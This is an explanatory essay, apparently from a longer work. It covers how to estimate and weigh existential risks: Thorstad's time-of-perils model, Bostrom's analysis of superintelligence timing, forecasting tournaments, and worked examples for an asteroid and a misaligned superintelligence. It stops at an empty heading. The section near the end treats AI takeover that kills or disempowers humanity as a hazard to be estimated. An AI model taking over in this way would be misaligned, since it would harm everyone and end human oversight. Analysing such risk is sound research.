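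In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower frontier AI development in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed that companies let outside evaluators work inside them, that the industry coordinate how fast it advances, and that countries cooperate. Admitting evaluators was the only step Anthropic committed to take without waiting for others. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, agreed and promised to match that commitment, according to Yeni Şafak's *Top AI leaders back Amodei's call to slow frontier development* (2026). But Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that the whole industry did not need to slow down, as ETV Bharat reported in *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026).

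A company acting alone can admit evaluators much more easily than it can slow down, because admitting them doesn't require letting its rivals get ahead. We would therefore expect this pattern if competition is keeping developers from being more cautious. However, the pattern doesn't show how much risk competition adds. Companies have commercial reasons to blame their rivals for the pace and to support rules that would bind those rivals.

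A proposal from July 2026 would go further. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the AI Futures Project, a non-profit research group, wants to delay superintelligence until 2040 to give the world time to prepare. Suppose this meant a delay of ten years. With a transition risk of 10% and other hazards at 0.1% a year, as in the earlier example, the delay would be worthwhile if it reduced the transition risk to below about 9.1%. That reduction is small, but ten more years of unrestrained competition might not achieve it. Developers would have to spend at least some of that time making their systems safer, and rivals would have to keep to the agreement even though each could gain by breaking it.

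## What the value of future generations does to an assessment

Assessing a hazard requires estimating how probable the disaster is, how bad it would be, and how small a probability is worth acting on. The number of people who might live in the future affects how bad the disaster would be and when it is worth acting, but not how probable it is. Even if we know that a ten-year delay would make catastrophe one percentage point less likely, we still have to judge how much that reduction is worth.

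In 2013 Bostrom wrote that perhaps the strongest reason to judge the total risk of the next few centuries "significant" is "the extreme magnitude of the values at stake". If "significant" means probable, this is a mistake. A house with a valuable painting in it is no more likely to burn down than the house next door, although its owner has a better reason to install sprinklers. His next sentence, that even a small probability of catastrophe could matter a great deal in practice, suggests that he meant "worth acting on". In 2002 Bostrom had kept probability and importance further apart. After setting his own estimate at 25% or more, he added that the subject would deserve very serious attention even at about 1%. (The Doomsday argument does treat the size of the future as evidence about probability, but it uses only the number of people, not the value of their lives.)

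In the simplest treatment, a measure is worthwhile if

reduction in probability × loss from the catastrophe > cost of the measure.

Suppose a measure to prevent a catastrophe costs as much as saving 1,000 lives in some other way. If the catastrophe would mean the loss of the 8 billion people now alive, the measure has to reduce its probability by at least one in 8 million to save as many lives in expectation. If the loss would be 10¹⁶ lives, a reduction of one in 10 trillion is enough. The required reduction is more than a million times smaller, but only a study of the hazard can show whether the measure achieves it.

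### Parfit's comparison and Bostrom's arithmetic

In 1984, the philosopher Derek Parfit asked readers to compare peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's population, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He expected most people to think the greater difference was between peace and the war with survivors, but he thought the difference between the two wars was much greater, because the Earth will stay habitable for at least another billion years and civilisation began only a few thousand years ago.

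With 8 billion people alive, the first war kills 7.92 billion and the second kills another 80 million. If only those deaths matter, Parfit's readers are right that the greater difference is between peace and the first war. If 10¹⁶ future lives matter too, and the survivors of the first war are certain to recover, the loss from the last 1% of deaths is more than a million times the loss from the first 99%. But if the survivors had only a 40% chance of ever rebuilding, and a world that never rebuilt were worth almost nothing, the first war would destroy 60% of the future's expected value, and the difference between peace and that war would again be the greater one.

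The figure of 10¹⁶ comes from Bostrom, who assumes a billion people living on the Earth at any time for a billion years, each for about a century. Reducing existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point, or 10⁻⁸, is then worth

10⁻⁸ × 10¹⁶ = 10⁸ lives,

or a hundred million. He regards this as conservative, because it leaves out space settlement and minds that run on computers. Including them, he takes 10⁵² lives as a lower bound. Even with only a 1% chance that this bound is right, a cut of a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point would be worth 10³⁰ expected lives. (His text gives the equivalent of 10²⁰, apparently a slip.)

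These calculations assume that lives usually have positive value, that their values add up, and that a life's value doesn't depend on when it takes place or whether the person already exists. Bostrom derives from them a rule of thumb called maxipok, which is to maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. He contrasts it with maximin, the rule of choosing the act with the best worst case. Since vacuum decay could reach us at any moment, the worst case is imminent extinction whatever we do, so maximin would favour immediate enjoyment.

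Maxipok is a guide only for people acting out of concern for humanity as a whole, and Bostrom accepts that there are other moral aims. The rule also treats all OK outcomes as equally good, so it favours the authoritarian world government in the earlier example, which removes a 1% risk of extinction but makes the future 5% worse for ever.

One can think extinction is terrible without adding up lives. The philosopher Robert Adams, whom Bostrom also quotes, describes humanity's future as a vast shared project to which we owe some loyalty. People may also have a duty to pass on what their ancestors left them. And anyone who is sure that genocide is wrong can hardly think that killing everybody is permissible. However, these reasons don't include a numerical value for preventing extinction that could be multiplied by a 10⁻⁸ reduction in its probability, so they support preventing extinction without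 showing that such a small reduction outweighs everything else.

### How later risks reduce the value of preventing this one

Bostrom's hundred million lives depend on humanity surviving the whole billion years once it has avoided the catastrophe in question. The philosopher David Thorstad (2023), in *High risk, low reward*, asks what happens if other catastrophes remain possible. He starts with a simple model from Ord. Each century that humanity survives has the same value v, and each brings the same risk of extinction r. The expected value of the future is then

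v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r.

At a risk of 20% per century the future is worth only 4v, or four centuries' value. At 0.1% it is worth 999v.

Now suppose a measure reduces this century's risk by a fraction f, from r to (1 − f)r, and leaves later centuries as they were. The chance of surviving this century rises by fr. Surviving it is worth v/r, which covers this century and everything expected after it, so

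gain = fr × v/r = fv.

The risk r cancels out, so the gain depends only on f and v. With r at 20% and f at 10%, the measure lowers this century's risk from 20% to 18% and gains 0.1v, a tenth of one century's value. Even removing this century's risk completely gains only v. Halving the risk from 20% to 10% is worth no more than halving it from 2% to 1%, because although the first prevents more risk, the future it protects has a lower expected value.

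A cut in percentage points, such as Bostrom's, is worth less in a more dangerous world. Its value is the size of the cut times v/r, where v is the value of a century and r is the risk per century. With a billion people on the Earth, v is about a billion lives, so at a constant 20% per century a cut of 10⁻⁸ is worth about 50 lives, compared with Bostrom's hundred million. The cut would keep most of the value Bostrom gives it only if the risk per century after this one stayed below about one in ten million.

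Thorstad tests several assumptions that would make prevention more valuable. If the value of each century grows in proportion to time, the 10% cut gains 0.5v. If it grows with the cube of time, as it might if humanity settled space in every direction, the cut gains 60.5v. But at a constant risk of 0.2% the same two assumptions give 50v and about 75 million v, so high risk still removes most of the value of the cut. A measure that cut the risk by 10% in every century would gain only about 0.56v at a risk of 20%. In *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, Thorstad (2024) identifies three common errors in such calculations and argues that correcting them might threaten the case for treating existential risk as a priority.

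Prevention still has value. Cutting one percentage point from the chance that 8 billion people die saves 80 million of them on average, not counting their descendants. Thorstad accepts that the benefits to living people alone may justify some measures. He disputes the claim that prevention is astronomically valuable, especially when the person making it also thinks the risk is very high.

### The time of perils

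Prevention regains its enormous value if the danger is temporary. The astronomer Carl Sagan described a "time of perils" in which a civilisation has gained the power to destroy itself but has not yet learned to control it. Suppose the risk is r for N centuries, including this one, and then falls permanently to a lower level s. Thorstad shows that the 10% cut then gains

fv[1 − (1 − r)^N] + fr(1 − r)^(N−1) × v(1 − s)/s.

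The first term is the gain during the dangerous period, which is never more than fv. The second is the gain from a better chance of reaching safety. If r is 20%, s is 0.01% and only this century is dangerous, the total is 0.02v + 0.02 × 9,999v, or about 200v. If the risk never fell, the same cut would be worth 0.1v.

The table gives the gain for other cases. The figures for two centuries and longer are Thorstad's, and the top row comes from applying his formula to a single century.

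| Length of the dangerous period | Later risk of 1% per century | Later risk of 0.1% | Later risk of 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 century | 2v | 20v | 200v |
| 2 centuries | 1.6v | 16v | 160v |
| 10 centuries | 0.4v | 2.8v | 26.9v |
| 50 centuries | 0.1v | 0.1v | 0.1v |

The period therefore has to be short and the later risk very low. Thorstad compares a person who faces a 20% chance of dying on each day of one weekend with someone who faces the same daily risk for a year. The first should spend a great deal to survive today. The second will almost certainly die within the year, and might do better to enjoy the time left.

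One argument for a short time of perils is that humanity will become wiser. Ord regards humanity as a young collective agent that may acquire patience, prudence and unity as it grows up. Thorstad thinks this argument lacks detail. For example, a world government would be responsible for at most about twenty times as many people as the government of a large country, so its reason to prevent extinction would be at most about twenty times as strong. But in the example above, the risk has to fall by a factor of 2,000.

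The economic argument is that richer societies will spend more on safety. Thorstad thinks it is one of the best arguments, but he doubts Aschenbrenner's early version of the model because it treats consumption as the cause of the danger, whereas most people who fear a high risk blame new technology. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's later version connects the danger to technology, but it assumes a single planner, while real countries have a reason to let each other pay for safety. Research on safety can also create new dangers. For example, spacecraft designed to deflect asteroids could also push them towards the Earth.

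Settling other planets would protect humanity from an asteroid or a supervolcano. But natural hazards make up only about one part in 1,700 of Ord's estimate of total existential risk, and a pathogen or a hostile superintelligence could probably reach Mars. Settlements light years apart would have more warning, but spreading that far would take many centuries.

Bostrom expects risk to be low after technological maturity, and not only because there would be many settlements. Few dangerous technologies would be left to discover, and people would have superintelligent advice on handling the rest. If superintelligence arrived this century, it could make the dangerous period very short. Thorstad leaves this argument aside because it raises too many questions about artificial intelligence for one paper. It is the most promising of the four arguments if the danger comes mainly from discovering new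 technologies, but much weaker if old inventions remain dangerous, as nuclear weapons have.

The possibility that the time of perils will end can dominate the calculation even if it is far from certain. If someone gives a 10% chance to the case worth 200v and a 90% chance to constant risk, the expected gain is about 20v. The forum essay *Extinction risk and longtermism* makes a related reply to Thorstad, quoting the philosopher Nick Beckstead, who thinks it overconfident to be nearly certain either that humanity will survive for a billion years or that it won't. The essay also notes that the economist Yew-Kwang Ng thinks the Stern Review's extinction risk of 0.1% a year is at least ten times too high. If annual risks of 0.1% and 0.01% are equally credible, humanity's expected survival time is the average of 1,000 and 10,000 years, or 5,500 years. A constant risk of about 0.018% a year, which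 is much closer to 0.01% than to 0.1%, would give the same expected survival time.

This reply is persuasive against anyone who uses a single best guess for r. It also implies that nearly all the value of prevention comes from the possibility that later centuries are safe. Evidence that every century will be dangerous therefore lowers the value of preventing any one hazard now.

### Whose lives count

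All these calculations count a distant life as much as a present one. Economists often discount future benefits by several per cent a year. At 3%, a life saved in 500 years counts for less than a two-millionth of a life saved today. All future years together are worth about 33 present ones, so the billion years hardly matter.

Many philosophers see no reason to value a life less just because it is lived later. Uncertainty about whether anyone will be alive is a better reason to discount, and Thorstad points out that a high existential risk already creates that uncertainty. A constant 20% risk per century has about the same effect as a discount rate of 0.22% a year. The Stern Review's 0.1% rate already represents the chance of extinction, so anyone who uses it shouldn't deduct that risk again.

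Person-affecting views limit concern differently. On the version relevant here, an outcome is bad only if it is bad for people who already exist, which changes which events count as disasters.

| Event | If all future people count equally | If only people now alive count |
|---|---|---|
| A virus kills everyone next year | 8 billion deaths and the loss of the whole future | 8 billion deaths |
| Fertility falls and humanity dies out over 300 years | The loss of nearly the whole future | Little harm |
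| Humanity safely reaches the posthuman stage, but 80 years late | The loss of a minute part of the future | Nearly everyone misses a much longer life |

The last case is the eighty-year delay. Bostrom said in 2002 that it would count as an existential disaster if a good future means above all one for people now alive. He added in a note that, on this definition, the 150,000 deaths that occur every day would be part of a disaster already in progress. He left open whether to define a good future this way.

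He has since analysed this point of view at length. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, considers only people now alive, who can expect about 40 more years on average. If superintelligence cured ageing, he estimates that they could expect about 1,400. Launching it at once, with a probability x of killing everyone, lengthens the average life if

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any x below about 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years instead, the limit would be 33%.

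The choice is usually between launching now and launching later, after more safety research. In the version that simply counts years of life, it is best to launch when the risk has fallen to

(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + g),

where m₀ is the yearly death rate before superintelligence (1/40), m₁ the rate afterwards (1/1,400), and g the rate at which research reduces the risk. If the risk starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year, the model recommends waiting about eight months and launching at 18.6%.

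The answer changes if the aim is to secure a vast future for all generations. The drawback of waiting is then the chance that some other hazard ends humanity first, rather than the death rate. If that chance is 0.1% a year and a successful launch makes humanity safe for good, the best time to launch under the corresponding formula is when the launch risk has fallen to about 0.9%, which takes 29 years. Both answers use the same assumptions about the dangers of superintelligence and progress in safety, but differ in whose lives are counted.

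In Bostrom's analysis, discounting future years favours a longer wait if superintelligence only lengthens life, but can favour a shorter one if it also makes life much better. People who are old or ill should generally want an earlier launch than the young and healthy. He advises moving quickly towards the capability and then perhaps pausing briefly before full deployment, when researchers can test the actual system. He adds that a badly designed pause could backfire, for instance by driving development into secret military programmes, and that his analysis doesn't by itself support any policy.

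The averages don't show how years of life are distributed, which most people would care about. A note in the paper allows the probability of doom to be read as the fraction of humanity that dies. Under the simple model, a launch certain to kill 97% of people would then be worthwhile if the remaining 3% lived 1,400 years each, because the average would rise from 40 years to 42. In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Häggström reads the paper as a case for accelerating AI, a position he finds abhorrent in present circumstances.

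*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* leaves the interests of future generations for later work, which, according to its forum version, "might never get done". A comment on the forum suggests treating the person-affecting view as part of a "moral parliament", in which several ethical views are each given some weight. Someone who gave weight to both that view and one that counts future generations would have to choose a wait between eight months and 29 years, and no estimate of the hazard could determine where in that range.

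### Acting on tiny probabilities

If 10⁵² lives are at stake, a one in 10⁴⁰ chance of securing them is worth 10¹² expected lives. By that measure, taking the chance is better than saving a billion people for certain. Philosophers call the willingness to make such choices fanaticism, and many regard it as a sign that something is wrong with simply multiplying probabilities by values.

One response is to treat probabilities below some threshold as zero, but the result depends on how one classifies hazards. Suppose the threshold is one in a million, and asteroids have a three in a million chance of ending humanity this century, which is enough to justify action. If someone divides asteroids into ten equally dangerous size classes, each class falls below the threshold and the whole hazard counts as zero. The rule can also discourage cooperation. If a million people could each reduce a risk by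 one in ten million, together they would reduce it by ten percentage points, yet each would have a reason to do nothing.

A more practical objection is that nobody can estimate such small changes in risk, or even tell whether they are improvements. Bostrom himself argues that if someone saved a billion lives, the side effects on existential risk, good or bad, would almost certainly matter more than the lives. A project that promises to reduce the risk by one in 10²⁰ also has side effects, which could easily increase the risk by more than that. As with the choice of whether to drop a pencil, there may be no reason to expect the remote possibilities to favour one act over another.

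These problems don't apply to every effort to reduce existential risk. Ord puts the risk from engineered pandemics at one in 30 this century. A programme that removed a hundredth of that risk would have a one in 3,000 chance of averting the catastrophe, which is small but not absurdly so, and would save about 2.7 million people now alive in expectation. The estimate may be wrong, but it doesn't depend on multiplying an enormous number by a minuscule one.

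### Improving the future instead of securing it

Maxipok also assumes that the main task is to avoid catastrophe. The philosopher William MacAskill (2025), in *Introducing Better Futures*, argues that making a surviving civilisation better may be of similar priority. Forethought's *Supplement* (2025) to his essays represents the expected value of the future as

S × F,

where S, for surviving, is the chance of avoiding a near-total loss of value this century, and F, for flourishing, is the expected value of the future if we do.

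*Summary of William MacAskill's "Better Futures"* gives his example. Suppose the chance of survival, S, is 80%, and the value of the future if we survive, F, is 10% of the value of the best feasible future. The product is 8%. Guaranteeing survival would raise it to 10%, a gain of two percentage points. Guaranteeing the best future for those who survive would raise it to 80%, a gain of 72 points, or 36 times as much. Increasing F from 10% to 12.5% would be worth as much as guaranteeing survival.

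The comparison depends on F being low. If a surviving civilisation could expect 90% of the best possible value, guaranteeing survival would gain 18 points and perfecting the future only eight. F also reflects anything that might go wrong after this century, so someone who expects extinction risk to stay high should give F a low value for that reason alone. Preventing later extinctions would then count as improving the future.

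MacAskill thinks that flourishing is the larger and more neglected problem but probably harder to make progress on. According to the summary, he considers this difficulty the strongest argument against his view. It is fairly clear how better vaccines might prevent an extinction, but much less clear what anyone could do now to make a civilisation a thousand years from now 2.5 percentage points better, or how they would know they had succeeded.

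The formula is useful even to someone who works only on prevention, because a measure such as global surveillance can raise S and lower F.

### Whether high stakes bias estimates

Someone who believes that 10¹⁶ lives are at stake may feel it is irresponsible to give a low probability. If an expert thinks a hazard has a 1% chance of ending humanity but reports 5% to be on the safe side, an official who multiplies that figure by the loss counts the stakes a second time. Selection could also inflate estimates, because people who already find a danger alarming are more likely to spend years studying it.

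There are also pressures to underestimate risk. A company that builds a dangerous technology has an incentive to believe it is safe, and Bostrom suggests that people avoid thinking seriously about depressing subjects. When he looked for evidence of bias in 2002, he found mixed results. In one survey, 94% of sociologists thought they were better at their jobs than their average colleague, and most people seem to think they are less likely than others to have common accidents. Yet many researchers believed that the public overestimates widely reported dangers, such as plane crashes. A more recent study suggested that people estimate risks fairly rationally. Bostrom warned against applying even firm results about personal risks to existential ones. None of these studies tested whether larger stakes lead people to give higher probabilities for the same event.

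Under Thorstad's calculation, advocates of prevention have less reason to exaggerate than one might expect, because overstating the danger of every century makes the future they hope to save look shorter. They can still gain by exaggerating the present danger while claiming that later centuries will be safe, so estimates of that form need particularly careful checking.

One partial check is to estimate separately the steps that don't depend on the stakes. For example, a pathogen may escape from a laboratory through a torn glove or a faulty filter, and a glove is no more likely to tear because the pathogen could kill everyone. Records of accidents with less dangerous organisms can therefore help estimate the chance of an escape, after allowing for the stricter precautions people take with deadly ones.

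## Putting direct and indirect evidence together for one hazard

Indirect evidence adjusts a probability estimated by studying the hazard itself, so the result depends heavily on how good that estimate is. Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020), in *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood*, reviewed 67 published estimates covering 13 kinds of hazard. They also informally rated ten methods on rigour, handling of uncertainty, accessibility to a small research group, and usefulness for policy.

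| Method | Rigour | Uncertainty | Accessibility | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analytical arguments, such as the Doomsday argument | Very low | Very low | High | Very low |
| Extrapolation and simple models | Low | Low | High | Low |
| Fault trees | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Bayesian networks | High/medium | High | Low | Medium |
| Adapting large scientific models | High | High | Very low | High |
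| One person's opinion | Low/medium | Very low | High | Low |
| Opinion surveys | Medium | Low | Medium | Low |
| Weighted surveys | Low/medium | Low | Low | Low |
| Structured elicitation | High/medium | Medium | Low | Medium |
| Prediction markets | Medium | Low | Medium | Low |

A fault tree starts from the disaster and works back through the combinations of failures that could produce it. A Bayesian network does the same but allows for failures that influence one another. Structured elicitation includes the Delphi technique, in which experts answer anonymously, read a summary of everyone's reasons, and answer again.

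The three methods with the best overall ratings are hard for a small group to use, and researchers have mostly relied on easier ones. In 45% of the sources, including every source on artificial intelligence, the estimate came at least partly from someone's opinion, without direct reference to a model, data or an analytical argument.

Estimates can differ widely even when they use the same explicit arithmetic. Two published estimates of the risk that influenza research would start a pandemic both multiplied the chance of a laboratory infection by the chance that containment fails, but they differed by a factor of more than ten million.

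Experts' answers also depend on how the interviewer questions them. When David Manheim asked infectious disease specialists how likely a natural disease was to kill a billion people, they tended to deny that it could happen. He then asked them for a fundamental reason why not, and had them think through what properties such a disease would need. After that, most gave usable answers that agreed reasonably well with each other. One still thought it impossible but could now give a reason: public health measures would always stop the disease in time.

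Beard and colleagues recommend more structured elicitation. They also complain that researchers keep repeating badly made estimates when better ones exist, and that many leave out their uncertainty because admitting it might make them look less credible.

### The main surveys

The 19% median for human extinction by 2100 comes from a survey by Anders Sandberg and Bostrom at a conference in Oxford in 2008. They warned that people should take the results "with a grain of salt". The median respondent gave superintelligent AI a 5% chance of killing a billion people by 2100 and the same chance of killing everyone. Respondents may have thought that such an AI would either be controlled or kill everyone, or they may have just picked 5% as a round number.

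The largest later exercise was the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. It had 89 experts and 80 "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions over periods of up to about two years. They made forecasts alone, discussed them in teams, and revised them. "Catastrophe" meant the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and "extinction" meant a human population below 5,000. The table combines medians from the institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* and the discussion below it with figures from a summary that Rose Hadshar wrote with the institute.

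| Event by 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 9% | 20% |
| Extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% |
| Catastrophe from AI | 2.13% | 12% |
| Extinction from AI | 0.38% | 3% |
| Extinction from nuclear weapons | 0.074% | 0.55% |

The two groups disagreed most, in percentage points, about AI. Hadshar writes that the superforecasters and Ord agree on the ratios between hazards and differ only on the absolute size of the risks. This is roughly true of nuclear and natural risk but not of AI, which Ord thinks is a hundred times as dangerous as nuclear war and the superforecasters think is about five times as dangerous.

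Nobody can check a forecast for 2100 now, so the institute rewarded participants for predicting each other's answers. Those who did this best gave lower estimates of risk. For example, the top fifth of superforecasters put the risk of extinction from AI at 0.088%. However, superforecasters scored better than experts mainly because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, many of whom they may have known. The experts weren't a neutral sample either. About 42% of them, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, had been to a meeting of the effective altruism movement, where worry about existential risk is common.

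Four months of discussion hardly changed anyone's mind, even with prizes for persuasion. In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) think this would be puzzling if participants had been weighing the evidence methodically, but makes more sense if they were looking to confirm what they already believed, knowing they wouldn't face an embarrassing result for decades. The people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts only for the long run.

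The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that superforecasters and experts did about equally well overall on the 38 near-term questions that had answers by mid-2025. Their records so far therefore give little reason to prefer either group's forecast for 2100.

The institute now runs a repeated survey of AI experts, superforecasters and the public. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, found that disagreement between experts accounted for only about half of the variation in their forecasts. The rest came from each expert's own uncertainty, which a list of single best guesses would not show. Most forecasts were far below what the heads of AI companies were predicting.

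In June 2026 the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree, before 2100, that artificial general intelligence exists. Assuming it does arrive by then, the median date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters (the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*). Forecasting what a panel will agree on differs slightly from forecasting the event itself. According to a comment on the institute's *Introducing LEAP*, it had to revise its presentation of an earlier result after a critic pointed out that it had blurred this difference.

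### Biased judgement as indirect evidence

If people's judgements err in a known direction, we can correct an estimate without learning anything new about the hazard. Bostrom proposed one such correction for "good-story bias", the tendency to overestimate the probability of scenarios that make good stories. Many films show human heroes defeating robot armies, but hardly any show everyone suddenly dying and nothing replacing them. He concluded that we should shift some probability from exciting hazards to boring ones, and possibly raise the total.

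This correction would be useful if we knew how large to make it, but he had no measurements. A single hazard can also include both scenarios that make good stories and scenarios that don't. The bias might therefore lead people to overestimate the chance of a war against robots and underestimate the chance of a machine killing everyone before they notice, with no clear effect on their estimate for AI as a whole.

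Research on ordinary risks is mixed and doesn't settle whether people overestimate or underestimate danger. About three quarters of motorists think they drive more safely than the typical driver, but one study found that the public overestimates many common threats to health. There is also some evidence that depressed people's views of themselves are more accurate than other people's, except about how hopeless their situation is.

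The wording of a question can matter far more than any of this. In a survey of the public connected with the tournament, asking for odds instead of percentages lowered the estimates of extinction risk by a factor of about a million. One of the institute's employees expected a smaller effect on the experts, because they had already formed views, and on the superforecasters, because they were used to small probabilities, but a smaller effect could still be large.

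Forecasts of total risk also don't match the sum of the forecasts for each hazard. The superforecasters' medians for extinction from AI, nuclear weapons, pathogens and other natural causes add up to about 0.47%, but their median for extinction from any cause was 1%. The difference might be an allowance for hazards that the tournament didn't ask about, or it might come from taking medians. If three forecasters each give 3% to a different hazard and zero to the other two, the median for every hazard is zero but the median total is 3%, even though each forecaster is consistent. Researchers can only tell these explanations apart by comparing each person's answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* describes newer questions that would allow this comparison, since they cover catastrophes directly caused by AI as well as those from any source.

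Participants who gave high estimates for AI tended to give high estimates for pathogens and nuclear weapons too. They may have had a good general reason, such as thinking that the world's institutions are weak, which would make all three more dangerous, or they may just be gloomy. In either case, one person's estimates for the three hazards are not independent evidence.

### The rule for combining

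Salmon's method for comparing two scientific theories also works for two hazards, if we count only the one that causes an existential catastrophe first. New evidence multiplies the ratio of their probabilities by the ratio of how likely the evidence is under each. Indirect evidence therefore raises one hazard's probability relative to the others only if it is more likely under that hazard than under the others.

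Suppose two invented hazards have probabilities of 4% and 1%, which leaves a 95% chance that the century passes safely. If the evidence is twice as likely under either catastrophe as in a safe century, the probabilities rise to 7.6% and 1.9%. Both nearly double, and the first hazard is still four times as likely as the second. If the evidence is twice as likely only under the more likely hazard, the probabilities become 7.7% and 0.96%. The less likely hazard then makes up 11% of the total risk instead of 20%, although nobody has learned anything about how it works.

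The rule applies only to evidence that isn't already in the starting figure. Suppose someone arrives at 1% after taking the silent sky into account, then triples the odds because of the silent sky. She gets 2.9%, or 8.3% if she does it again. This is an easy mistake to make with published estimates. Beard and colleagues think Bostrom reached his figure of at least 25% by starting from analytical arguments and adjusting for other evidence. Anyone who starts from his 25% and adds something for the Great Filter would be counting the silent sky twice.

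Indirect arguments can also be incompatible with each other. The self-indication assumption greatly strengthens the case for a filter ahead of us, but it cancels the Doomsday argument. Someone who raises her estimate of the risk because of both arguments has accepted the assumption in one calculation and rejected it in the other.

### A large asteroid

Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall use a figure of about one impact every six million years for asteroids at least five kilometres across, which is a chance of about 1 in 60,000 per century. If one in ten such impacts would cause an existential catastrophe, a fraction invented here for illustration, the direct estimate is 1 in 600,000 per century, or about 1.7 in a million. By comparison, the superforecasters put the chance of extinction by 2100 from all natural causes other than disease at 43 in a million.

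*The survival record* barely changes this probability. At 1 in 600,000 per century, humanity had a 99.7% chance of surviving its first 2,000 centuries. If every such impact were fatal, the chance would still have been 96.7%. The record rules out a 1% chance per century of extinction by asteroid, but it is very weak evidence for choosing between the invented one-in-ten chance that such an impact is fatal and certainty that it is.

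*The silent sky* doesn't change the probability either, because asteroids can't explain why almost every civilisation fails. If a filter lay ahead, asteroids would make up a smaller share of the total risk. *The simulation argument* has a similar effect, since it adds shutdown to the list of dangers but provides no evidence about asteroid orbits.

In the earlier example with two possible totals, *The Doomsday argument* would multiply the estimate by about 91, to roughly 1 in 6,600, without changing the asteroid's share among the hazards. Someone who rejects the argument should keep the original estimate.

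*The catch-all category* reduces the asteroid's share without changing its probability. But a possible mistake in the analysis matters here because the estimate is so small. If, for illustration, there is a 1% chance that the analysis is badly wrong, and the risk in that case is 1 in 10,000, the estimate rises by more than half.

*Biased judgement* can't affect the count of impacts. It can affect the one in ten, which is a guess about how people would cope.

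*The state of the wider system* changes the danger itself. If dependence on long-distance trade made one asteroid impact in five catastrophic, the risk would double. If astronomers and engineers could deflect nine asteroids in ten, the risk would fall to 1 in 6 million.

*The value of future generations* affects how much is worth spending to reduce the risk. Eliminating the whole risk for a century would save, on average, about 13,000 of the 8 billion people now alive. If humanity is otherwise safe, counting Bostrom's 10¹⁶ future lives raises that figure to about 17 billion, which would justify buying a much more expensive telescope.

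### A misaligned superintelligence

The obvious starting figures are the tournament's 3% from AI experts and 0.38% from superforecasters. They don't quite fit the hazard, because they include extinction caused by people misusing AI and exclude a takeover that leaves humans alive but powerless.

These estimates also depend on timing. In a survey after the tournament, participants re-estimated the risk by 2100, assuming that artificial general intelligence would arrive by 2070. Among those who replied, the superforecasters' median rose from 0.225% to 1% and the experts' from 2% to 6%. People who find the panel's more recent dates convincing should therefore give more weight to these higher figures. Evidence about timing is still direct evidence, since it concerns when the hazard could first appear.

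Humanity's survival record doesn't change the probability estimate for AI, because nobody has ever lived alongside a superintelligence. It does affect the estimate of AI's share of the total risk. Natural extinction risk is probably below about 0.1% a century, so it can't be a large part of the experts' 6% total.

*The silent sky* may reduce AI's share. Suppose AI accounts for half of that 6%, and that scientists then find independent life on Mars, which doubles (an invented figure) the odds of every other catastrophe relative to a safe century. The other hazards rise from 3% to 5.8% and AI falls from 3% to 2.9%, so AI's share of the total falls from a half to about a third. The example leaves AI out of the doubling because a superintelligence would probably be visible, unless it did not spread into space.

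*The Doomsday argument* could raise or lower the estimate, depending on whether our successors belong to our reference class. In the earlier example, the probability of replacement was 4.5% under one answer and 97.9% under the other. Someone who thinks both answers equally likely would average these figures and get about 51%, close to the 49.5% she started with.

*The simulation argument* is hard to apply to AI takeover because a takeover wouldn't necessarily prevent technological maturity. The AIs might reach it themselves and run simulations of their makers. So even someone who is sure we aren't simulated, and therefore thinks civilisations are more likely to fail before maturity, can't simply attribute the added risk to AI.

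*The catch-all category* again reduces the hazard's share but not its probability. A mistake in the reasoning is as likely to lower the estimate as to raise it. If the reasoning behind the 3% has a 10% chance of being worthless, and the true risk in that case could be anywhere from 0% to 20%, the corrected figure lies between 2.7% and 4.7%.

*Biased judgement* matters more here than it did for the asteroid, because without a count of past events the whole figure is a judgement. We don't know whether to correct the figure up or down.

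*The state of the wider system* can greatly change the danger. Suppose careful testing would prevent one takeover in three, and the 3% estimate holds only if developers do it. If competition leads them to skip the tests, the risk is 4.5%.

*The value of future generations* matters less to whether we should act on this hazard than it does for asteroids. Reducing the risk by a hundredth would save 2.4 million living people on average if the experts' 3% is right, or about 300,000 if the superforecasters' 0.38% is right. Saving either number would justify a substantial programme, even without counting anyone born later. Future generations matter much more to how long we should be willing to wait for superintelligence, as in Bostrom's comparison of eight months with 29 years.

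### The considerations and the four origins

The table extends these results to the other kinds of hazard.

| Consideration | Natural | Human-made | Simulation-related | Catch-all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survival record | Limits the probability of extinction | Probability unchanged, share rises | Nothing | Limits only hazards as old as humanity |
| Silent sky | Probability unchanged, share falls if a filter is ahead | Probability rises if a filter is ahead and the hazard could be it | Nothing | The same as for human-made hazards |
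| Doomsday argument, if sound | Probability rises | Probability rises, except perhaps for takeovers by successors | Probability rises | Probability rises |
| Simulation argument | Probability unchanged, share falls slightly | Probability may rise for someone sure we aren't simulated | Probability rises from almost nothing | The same as for human-made hazards |
| Wider system | Probability moves with people's ability to cope | Probability moves at every stage | No known effect | Probability moves with general resilience |
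| Future generations | Threshold moves | Threshold moves | Threshold moves, but there is little to do | Threshold moves |
| Biased judgement | Correction to guesses about consequences | Correction of unknown direction | Correction of unknown direction | Probability may need raising, since an unknown hazard has no story |

### Do the indirect arguments constrain technological risks?

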